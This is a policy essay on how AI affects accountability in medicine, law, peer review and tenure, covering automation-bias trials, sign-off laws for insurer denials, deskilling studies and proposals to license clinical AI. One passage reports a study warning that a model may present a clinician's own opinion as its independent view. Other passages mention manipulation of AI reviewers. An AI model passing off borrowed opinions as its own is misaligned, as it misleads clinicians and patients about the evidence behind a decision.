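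Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the error and linking it to the AI. Doctors who treat a patient for dangerously high potassium may not know that software renewed the patient's lisinopril. Nash and colleagues expect incident reports alone to be insufficient, because staff underreport problems with medical devices. Reports also can't provide an error rate, because they leave out the cases that went well.

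After publishing the guidance, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate for organisations that meet its AI standards, which cover monitoring, among other areas. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. A patient can take the certificate as evidence that the network has a process for checking its AI, but not that any particular tool works.

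### Running old cases again

Software has a large advantage over clinicians in an audit because auditors can give it the same cases twice. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran an old and a new version of a commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms taken between 2009 and 2018. No radiologist could read that many again, and her judgment would have changed since 2009.

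The new version did better overall. It gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642. 58 cancers moved into the top category and 11 dropped out of it, including three that both radiologists had considered suspicious. Among the 200 cancers that came to light between screenings, the number with the top score fell only from 90 to 89, but 23 had moved up and 24 had moved down. A hospital that compared only the totals would miss these changes. If it ran its old cases through the new version before installing it, it could examine the cancers that had dropped out of the top category.

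The same method could improve the morbidity and mortality conference. A doctor can only guess whether she would have acted differently had she seen a blood test. With an AI system, the conference can add the test to the record and run the case again, several times if the answers vary, to see whether the system acts differently.

Old cases are limited evidence. The Norwegian researchers knew about a cancer only if a radiologist found it or it came to light within two years, so a slow-growing tumour that everyone missed counts as a healthy result. All the images also came from one model of X-ray machine, and the British audit shows how much machines vary. Re-running a case also tests only the software, not what a tired doctor does with its score.

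Auditors also need access to the version of the model that made the original decision. If a hospital rents a model, the provider may withdraw it, as nearly happened to the essay researchers, and then nobody can run the case again. Hospitals could ask for a contractual right to use old versions for at least as long as patients can bring a claim.

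## Does a human sign-off keep a professional accountable?

An audit finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, so most professions also require a named person to approve AI output before anyone acts on it. This sign-off keeps a professional accountable if she can realistically find the errors and is free to refuse, but few rules require a check that both conditions hold.

### Laws that reserve a decision for a person

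Lawyers must verify the citations in an AI-drafted brief, and a physician approves every renewal in the first phase of Utah's pilot. The most detailed requirements apply to American health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, most of them to review requests for approval.

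The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The insurer's letter to the treating doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number.

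Arizona, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws (American Medical Association, *State Legislative Activity*, 2025), as has Georgia (PYMNTS, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, 2026).

| State | Rule for denials based on medical necessity |
|---|---|
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director reviews each one and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
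| Nebraska | An algorithm may not be the sole basis |
| Texas | An automated system may not make the decision, even partly |
| Georgia, from 2027 | A human reviewer must first conduct a review that involves a clinical peer |

These laws differ more than they seem to. In Nebraska, a doctor who glances at the algorithm's reasons and agrees has probably satisfied the law, because the algorithm was not the only basis for the decision. In Texas, this might be illegal if the algorithm had in effect made part of the decision. All five laws focus on denials, which makes sense because a wrong denial may deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. California also requires any software that reviews requests, including those that end in approval, to use the patient's own clinical information, not discriminate and be open to inspection.

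Many workers get little from these laws. Monahan points out that ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, overrides much state law on employers' health plans and offers patients only limited remedies.

A sign-off is supposed to preserve the signature assumption and the correction assumption. A doctor who approves a denial is supposed to have formed a judgment about the patient, and a board can question, teach or punish her. The telephone number California requires is a practical way to make her answerable, because it connects the treating doctor to whoever signed, but the signer may know nothing about the case.

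ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple program had flagged the claims by comparing tests with a list of accepted diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, licensed doctors approved all of these denials while exercising judgment in almost none of them.

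### How often doctors catch a wrong answer

Even doctors who read the case may miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

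Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physician's reasoning. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half the cases in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT without being told to.

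The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It does show that training and time are weak protection. The physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, far longer than a prescription renewal usually takes.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They wrote down an answer to each question before seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. They then judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

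A reviewer's main job is to notice when the system is wrong, and the doctors did much worse at this. In 48 decisions the doctor had the right answer and the system did not, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no source supporting the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it.

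The published counts imply that the system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had the right answer to 48 of these (52%) at first, but to only 31 (34%) after seeing the system's answer. The system was right 87.5% of the time overall, so the doctors would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had accepted all its answers. Multiple-choice questions favour the system, because a real patient can tell the doctor things that the question leaves out. The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind current models.

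Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI advice but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

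In all these experiments the system was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. Doctors might take more care with real patients, but a system that is nearly always right gives them less reason to check.

The evidence from real care is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with physicians' notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. They also saw the patients themselves, unlike a doctor who approves items in a queue. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health with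 100 hospital admissions, in which residents (doctors in training) edited discharge summaries drafted by AI or by physicians. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of the physicians' drafts, yet senior doctors later found more errors in the AI's.

### Do experienced doctors lose the skill?

A reviewer also has to stay able to do the work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the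 software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

AI may not have caused the drop of six points in three months, because the centres also did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so they could take more patients off the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre UK that the workload might explain the drop, in comments that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than before the centres introduced it. Such software normally raises detection, so something else had probably changed, such as the pace of work or the mix of patients. However, the drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

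Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. But the Norwegian researchers looked for lasting effects after the software had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a temporary loss of attention could explain both results. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a three-year study at a single centre also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI, but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

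The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they accept wrong advice. But in all three studies, the doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves. None of the studies covers doctors who only approve the software's decisions, and who therefore get less practice.

### Two errors a day under one name

Suppose a physician signs off on 1,000 AI-proposed prescription renewals a day, and 0.5% of them, or five, are wrong. If she catches 60% of the errors, a better rate than in the dermatology study, she stops three and the other two go out under her name. Over a year of 250 working days, that adds up to about 500 wrong renewals.

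In an eight-hour day she has 29 seconds for each renewal, and she encounters a real error about every 90 minutes. If she also wrongly rejects 1% of the sound renewals, she stops about ten sound ones a day along with the three bad ones.

Her patients are safer than you might conclude from these numbers. A doctor who handles 100 renewals a day without AI and gets 2% of them wrong also makes two errors a day, but each of his patients faces ten times the risk that hers do. A board that counts only complaints would rate the two doctors equally bad, so it should also consider how many decisions each one made.

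It is fair to discipline the reviewer if she approved a renewal without opening the record, or lied about it afterwards, because she controlled that conduct and a warning could change it. It is much less fair if she read every case as well as 29 seconds allow, because another competent doctor would have missed about as many errors. Suspending her would put that other doctor in the same job, so the correction assumption fails too.

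The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, mishandled the aircraft and received much of the blame.

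Many professionals fall between these cases, because they know they cannot check 1,000 decisions a day and sign anyway. A board could reasonably discipline a doctor who does this for accepting the arrangement, even if nobody could have caught the particular error. That would be harsh on a junior employee who would lose her job by refusing, but fair to a medical director who set the pace. A lawyer in private practice has less excuse than either, since she chooses how many briefs to file and can look up each case in a few minutes.

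### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, doubts that better wording would fix these rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in areas like courts and public benefits, and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. Green would require the agency to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

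In several trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone, which supports his first claim. If that holds in practice, a sign-off requirement provides someone to blame without making patients safer.

There are two good replies to Green. First, a reviewer may serve purposes other than accuracy, such as noticing that the patient no longer wants the treatment, which a test with one right answer cannot measure. Second, Green wrote about officials who oversee government software, whereas a doctor has a licence to lose and a professional duty to the patient. But the people who followed wrong advice in the trials were doctors too, which weakens the second reply. Neither reply supplies the evidence Green demands, but a hospital could, by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

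### When review works

Reviewers need enough time for each case. At three minutes each, 1,000 renewals take 50 hours, or an eight-hour day for seven reviewers. This removes much of the saving, so employers will be tempted to set a faster pace. They could also make each check easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A screen that shows the latest kidney test beside the proposed lisinopril renewal would let a doctor check the result in seconds, when she might otherwise have to search for it.

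Having doctors make a judgment before they see the AI's opinion helps less than one might expect. The doctors in Chanda's study all committed to an answer first and still gave up a third of their right answers when the system disagreed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. According to *AI Consilium*, both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, so the order may not matter much for accuracy.

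A reviewer is easier to hold accountable if she records her own answer before seeing the AI's, because a board can later see that she formed a judgment and whether she abandoned it. She should record it where the model can't read it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may work a clinician's opinion into its later output as though it had reached that view on its own, and she would then take her own mistake for a second opinion. Judging first takes as long as doing the case without AI, so a clinic would probably require it only for a sample of cases.

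Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention to the right cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 advice that was deliberately wrong in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different developers. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The light works only if the rating models detect the error. If they all make the same mistake, it shows green and the reviewer has even less reason to check.

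An employer can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting some. Airport security has done this for years, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If the clinic added 20 planted errors a day to the 1,000 renewals, it would have 400 after 20 working days, enough to measure a 60% catch rate to within about five points. The clinic's software would have to keep every planted case from reaching a pharmacy.

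Planting errors might also improve the reviewing. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it far more often when it is rare, and the 20 planted cases would raise the share of errors in the queue from 0.5% to about 2.5%. They would also change the basis for discipline, because the results would show whether one reviewer is missing most of the planted errors while her colleagues catch them, or whether all the reviewers miss them because the clinic has designed a job that nobody can do.

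The right to refuse has to exist in practice as well as in law. Under Georgia's law, AI may not override the clinical peer's judgment, but her employer can still put pressure on her. STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the tool did not decide coverage. With a target like that, an employee who disagrees with the algorithm risks a poor performance rating.

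Records of refusals would help a regulator tell whether reviewers are reading the cases. The reviewer in the example should stop about three true errors a day, so a month without a refusal would suggest that nobody was reading them. The Doctors Not AI Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would bar health insurers from presuming that AI output is valid and require a human to evaluate the patient independently (Skeete, 2026). An inspector could hardly enforce these requirements without records of refusals.

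### Reviewers who never did the routine cases

Today's reviewers learned their work before AI did it. A doctor who spots a dangerous lisinopril renewal may remember a patient from her first year on the wards whose potassium rose. Routine cases taught her what normal looks like, and she needs that to notice an exception. If software takes over the routine work, the next generation will have to review decisions they have seldom made themselves.

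In the mammogram study, inexperienced readers did worst when given wrong suggestions, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often. In the worked example, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors instead of 60% misses three or four errors a day. The trials may therefore overstate how well sign-off will work in fifteen years, because many of their participants trained without AI.

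Doctors might also learn from using AI, and the Norwegian study tested this. Its seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. Nearly all of the difference between the first and last figures disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The study found no sign of harm, but three of the seven doctors did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit.

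Those trainees still held the instrument and made each decision, so someone who learns by approving finished answers may have a different experience. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees' reasoning may weaken if they use AI as an answer engine, though the warning draws partly on opinion papers and surveys. Nobody has yet followed a group of doctors who learned mainly by approving AI decisions, because there hasn't been time.

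Practice on old cases could replace some of the lost experience. In a week, a trainee might work through 200 past renewals, chosen to include the rare dangerous ones, and find out at once which she got wrong. On the wards she might wait years to see as many dangerous ones. But she would miss the conversations with patients, and she would know that nothing depended on her answers.

Hospitals could also keep some routine work for trainees, as radiologists have proposed for normal chest X-rays. This is slower than letting the software do it, and the hospital that pays for the slower work may not employ the trainee ten years later, so a hospital that considers only its own costs will leave the training to others.

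## Which of these institutions breaks first?

Peer review is already failing, though the damage from the shortage of trained reviewers will take years. A reviewer can hand the work to a chatbot for almost nothing, and few people will notice. Medical boards will probably fail next, in states where officials can admit an AI system without the board's consent. Clinical audit and tenure are losing their value more slowly, and bar discipline and licensing will probably last longest.

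Here, "breaks" means that people can no longer rely on an institution's results for a large share of its work. One bad decision isn't enough, since all six institutions made many before AI.

### Three ways of failing

An institution is overwhelmed when it receives more cases than its members can judge. In December 2026, *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) described a journal that rejected Turner's paper unread because its "current reviewing capacity" had not kept pace with submissions. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months.

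A bypassed institution can still judge well, but another authority lets the AI system into the profession without the institution's agreement, as Utah did when it approved AI prescription renewals.

An emptied institution follows the same steps as before, but its results no longer mean what people think they mean. If a chatbot writes every review of a paper, the editor still receives four reports with scores. This failure is the hardest to notice because the paperwork is complete and nobody has an obvious reason to complain. Overload can lead to it, since a reviewer with too many papers is more tempted to use a chatbot.

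### What makes an institution fail quickly

Delegation spreads fastest when it is easy and hidden, because nobody has to approve it. An institution fails more slowly when errors leave a visible trace, since someone can find them and demand a remedy, and when a named person with something to lose answers for the result. Another body's power to overrule the profession can help or harm. Utah's officials kept a pilot running against their medical board's advice, while courts often punish a lawyer before the bar does.

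The table lists the institutions in the order in which they are likely to break.

| Institution | Cheap, hidden delegation? | Visible trace? | Named person answers? | Can another body overrule? | Assumption that fails | Way of failing | Strongest fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Yes | Seldom | Only to the editor | Rarely | Effort, independence | Emptied at conferences, overwhelmed at journals | AI wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews |
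| Medical boards | No, the state agrees openly | Yes, in system logs | Not for Utah's AI renewals | Yes | Person, signature | Bypassed | Utah refused its board's request to suspend the pilot |
| Clinical audit | No, hospitals buy the system | Only if someone measures | Sometimes | Rarely | Independence | Partly emptied | Widely used sepsis model missed 67% of cases |
| Tenure | Yes | Seldom | Yes, the candidate | Yes, administrators | Signature, carry-over | Emptied, after a delay | Under common authorship rules, people would have to sign Claude's proof |
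| Bar discipline | Yes | Yes, for invented cases | Yes, the signing lawyer | Yes, but courts support it | Correction, in part | Holds while a lawyer signs | Opponents noticed false citations within about four weeks |
| Licensing | No | Sometimes | Yes, the licence holder | Yes, by law or waiver | Person, carry-over | Holds, except where a state waives it | Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people |

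### Peer review

Researchers are submitting more papers without agreeing to review many more. Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites Springer Nature's report that submissions rose by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million, and eight years of data from a major submission system. In that data, editors more than doubled their invitations to review, but the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If invitations had exactly doubled, researchers would have accepted 44 for every 43 before. AI is not the only cause, since acceptance was falling before ChatGPT. The academics interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (2026) all described a system that was under strain long before generative AI.

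Achim's model gives one reason reviewers might withdraw. An editor cannot directly see how good a piece of research is, but can see how ambitious it looks, and ambitious papers used to take a lot of work. As AI makes them easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones. The editor can demand still broader papers to tell the two groups apart, but these take longer to review. Eventually reviewers spend more of their time on weak work, and some stop reviewing because they contribute less to science per hour. The argument depends on quality being hard to see. If editors could observe it, making research easier to produce would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge in the model.

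There is some evidence that manuscript quality has become harder to judge. Achim cites a study in which more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for human-written manuscripts but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones.

AI can also speed up reviewing, but *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) derives that this shortens the queue only if AI saves more human time than the extra submissions take up. If AI checks cut the time per review by 20% while submissions rise by 30%, reviewers' total work still grows by 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04).

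Overload alone probably wouldn't break peer review, at least at conferences. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI roughly tripled its committee for 2026 while submissions doubled. NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers in 2021 as in 2014, and its decisions were about as consistent as before. The larger danger at conferences is that a reviewer can now submit a plausible report without reading the paper. Journals can't easily make authors review in return, so overload is a more immediate problem for them.

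### The other five

Medical boards break second because officials can bypass them with only one agreement per product. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the Utah pilot, according to AP. A later version of the story, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), adds that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's AI office has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board. The slides also state, without giving figures, that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the renewals, but it does not restore the board's authority.

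The boards have lost control of very few decisions so far, so their place in the order is a prediction. The same waivers also bypass licensing. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told AP that Utah had in effect crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license". Licensing comes last because a state has to waive it product by product, human applicants still sit the same examinations and do the same supervised practice, and some legislatures are tightening the rules.

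Clinical audit would come first by date alone, since hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for about three years before the best-known independent test of it appeared, but that failure concerned one tool. Auditors can still check care against written standards, so they are mainly losing the outliers that reveal unexpected problems. How fast they lose them depends on how many clinics adopt the same systems.

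Universities rarely change how they decide tenure, but that doesn't mean tenure will last longest. An institution can be emptied when its procedure stays the same while its evidence loses meaning. Tenure committees rely on papers that passed peer review, so the problems with peer review affect their decisions too. They may also mistake the use of AI for talent, since a study that Achim cites estimates that researchers who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts.

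Tenure will probably fail after peer review but before bar discipline, because a tenure file covers years of past work. A candidate up for tenure in 2026 probably started around 2020, so part of her file predates ChatGPT. By 2029 almost none of a typical file will, and by 2032 a candidate may have done all her work with tools at least as good as today's.

Bar discipline is holding up because a lawyer still signs filings and because other bodies act on a suspension. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended the lawyer Mike Singh Sethi over AI-invented material in a brief and false statements about it. The Board of Immigration Appeals suspended him within a month, so he could not simply continue practicing there (*Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, 2026).

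But discipline covers only cases that have a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which people represented themselves had long averaged 11% and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth was concentrated in cases that rely on formulaic documents, which suggests that AI contributed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the study's reliance on software that detects AI text, because the cited accuracy test did not include legal documents. That weakens the estimate of how many filings AI wrote, but not the figures for self-representation, which come from court records.

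### Peer review was unreliable before AI

One objection is that AI cannot break peer review because it never worked. Two experiments at NeurIPS measured how much a paper's acceptance depended on who reviewed it. In 2014 the conference's chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

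*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. They disagreed on 203 (23%), compared with about 35% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% if the decisions had been random. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

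Peer review was therefore better than chance, but it was poor at choosing the best papers and better at rejecting weak ones. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers accepted in 2014, but did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result supports their advice to rely less on publications at top conferences when judging researchers. A tenure committee that relied heavily on such publications was already reading too much into them before AI arrived.

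The experiments don't rule out AI making peer review worse, though. Cortes and Lawrence point out that "consistency does not imply correctness", and that varied errors may keep reviewers from always rejecting the same type of paper. AI reviewers are more likely to make the same errors as each other. If NeurIPS repeated the experiment now and the committees agreed more often, that could mean reviewing had improved, or that reviewers on both committees had used the same model.

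A stronger form of the objection is that AI may review better than humans. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington 2026) compared AI reviews of 124 papers with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. The AI reviews, from Claude Opus 4.8, did better on every criterion measured and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another company's model did most of the judging, but former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews.

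King and Worthington's results make a good case for labelled AI reviews, but not for secret ones. A journal that switched to labelled AI reviews might well check its papers better than it does now. But the human reviewers were told to help authors improve their drafts, not to decide whether a paper deserved publication. King and Worthington also did not measure what happens when a whole field relies on AI reviewers.

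Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes one arrangement in which AI would openly review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys, and human experts would review complex ones. Humans would also check a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers. Peer review could recover in this form, though reviewers would supervise part of the judging instead of doing it all themselves.

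### Caught errors can be a good sign

Courts have recorded thousands of AI fabrications and no comparable count exists for tenure cases, but that does not make the bar the weaker institution. A lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look up every citation, so invented cases tend to come to light, and some have led to sanctions. Reviewers have less reason to check references. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites a finding of invented references in more than 50 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025.

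The number of caught errors is therefore a poor measure of an institution's health without some idea of how many it misses.

### Adoption may be slow

The criteria describe how easily an institution could fail, but actual use may lag well behind. In July, AP reported that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon, but by November Doctronic had not done so. A cautious state, wary patients or a single serious injury could delay the bypassing of medical boards for years.

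This objection is much weaker for peer review. Doctronic needed a contract with the state, but a reviewer can use AI with just a browser, as can a lawyer drafting a brief or a candidate writing papers for her tenure file. If adoption is slow, peer review would therefore still break first, but tenure could break before medical boards.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records. It found the strongest evidence on the growth of AI-assisted writing and reviewing, manipulation of AI reviewers, and institutions' responses, and much less on how people adapt to new rules or on long-term effects. Conferences could adapt faster than reviewers learn to evade the rules, in which case peer review would stay damaged without getting much worse.

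### Other forecasts

The closest published ranking, in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), covers government services. The paper collects 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in requests. It puts the near-term risk highest where a successful request is worth a lot and the effort of applying used to keep numbers down, as with court claims and tax returns. By that reasoning, peer review is also highly exposed, because a publication can win its author a job and writing a paper used to take months. Medical licensing is much less exposed, because applicants must train and sit examinations in person.

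They rank court claims high, but the bar can still be among the last institutions to break. They are estimating the load on courts, much of which comes from people without lawyers, and a bar can keep disciplining its members while the courts fill up.

Schmitz and colleagues found that the strain has been moderate so far, and they expect fees, limits on submissions and similar measures to stop most surges. Journals would find submission limits hard to apply. A funder can cap applications because it receives all of them, but Meg Patterson, one of the researchers behind the Texas A&M proposal, notes that there are thousands of journals and that publishers can't track what an author sends to each.

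Other forecasts cover institutions more broadly, without ranking them by speed. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that without rules to limit AI, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution" for the rule of law, higher education and the press, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). Schneier and Sanders's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) also predicts trouble wherever the difficulty of writing used to limit how much text institutions received, but says some institutions may come out stronger. One of its examples is the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which closed to submissions in 2023 because of AI-written stories. It later reopened, and its editors say they can separate human from AI work well enough, though Schneier and Sanders doubt anyone can keep doing so for long.

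## Should AI systems be licensed like clinicians?

Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions by promising not to enforce its licensing law against the company behind it. Several groups propose replacing such promises with a licence that an AI system, or its company, must earn and can lose. Their proposals borrow heavily from the licensing of doctors. Supervised practice and a limited scope transfer well to software, but examinations and disciplinary hearings transfer badly because states designed them for people.

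### Why device approval suits narrow tools

American regulators usually treat medical software as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before sale. According to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks. The process works for a program that picks out high-risk lung lesions, because its maker can test it on scans with known diagnoses.

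Eric Bressman and his co-authors would license language models used in medicine much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A language model may interpret a blood test, choose an antibiotic dose and answer a worried patient, so no single test covers what it will do. One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins, which makes it unclear who answers to the regulator. Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a senior fellow, makes this point in its summary of their article.

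### An examination, a residency and a limited scope

Under their scheme, a system would first take technical tests of set competencies, similar to a national board examination. It would then go through a supervised pilot, which they compare to a residency, at nationally accredited "implementation centers". The licence would list the functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which of those functions to allow locally, as hospitals already decide which operations each surgeon may perform, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a threshold.

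To stay licensed, the system would have to pass updated tests every year and report its clinical results. A digital board would receive complaints. It could put the system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, suspend or revoke the licence, and enter the case in a public database. Ideally, a new federal board would oversee this process. Alternatively, the FDA could do the testing, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The second arrangement would return to the profession some of the authority that Utah's officials now exercise.

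The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions or under a restricted licence, while developers would be liable for low-risk functions that the system performs with more autonomy. The principle is fair, because whoever controls a decision should answer for it. But doctors often fail to catch wrong advice, so keeping the supervising doctor liable may blame her for errors she had little chance of finding. The rule also gives developers a reason to prefer a nominal supervisor to full autonomy, since the supervisor would then be liable instead of them.

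Alon Bergman, also at Penn, and the physicians Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a stricter version in the medical journal JAMA on 29 April 2026. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, reproduces the opening, in which they argue that the shortage of clinicians and the advance of AI should be treated together as a policy problem. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman says that AI assistance can only help existing doctors do more. He thinks that closing a gap of tens of thousands of physicians requires some systems to handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision.

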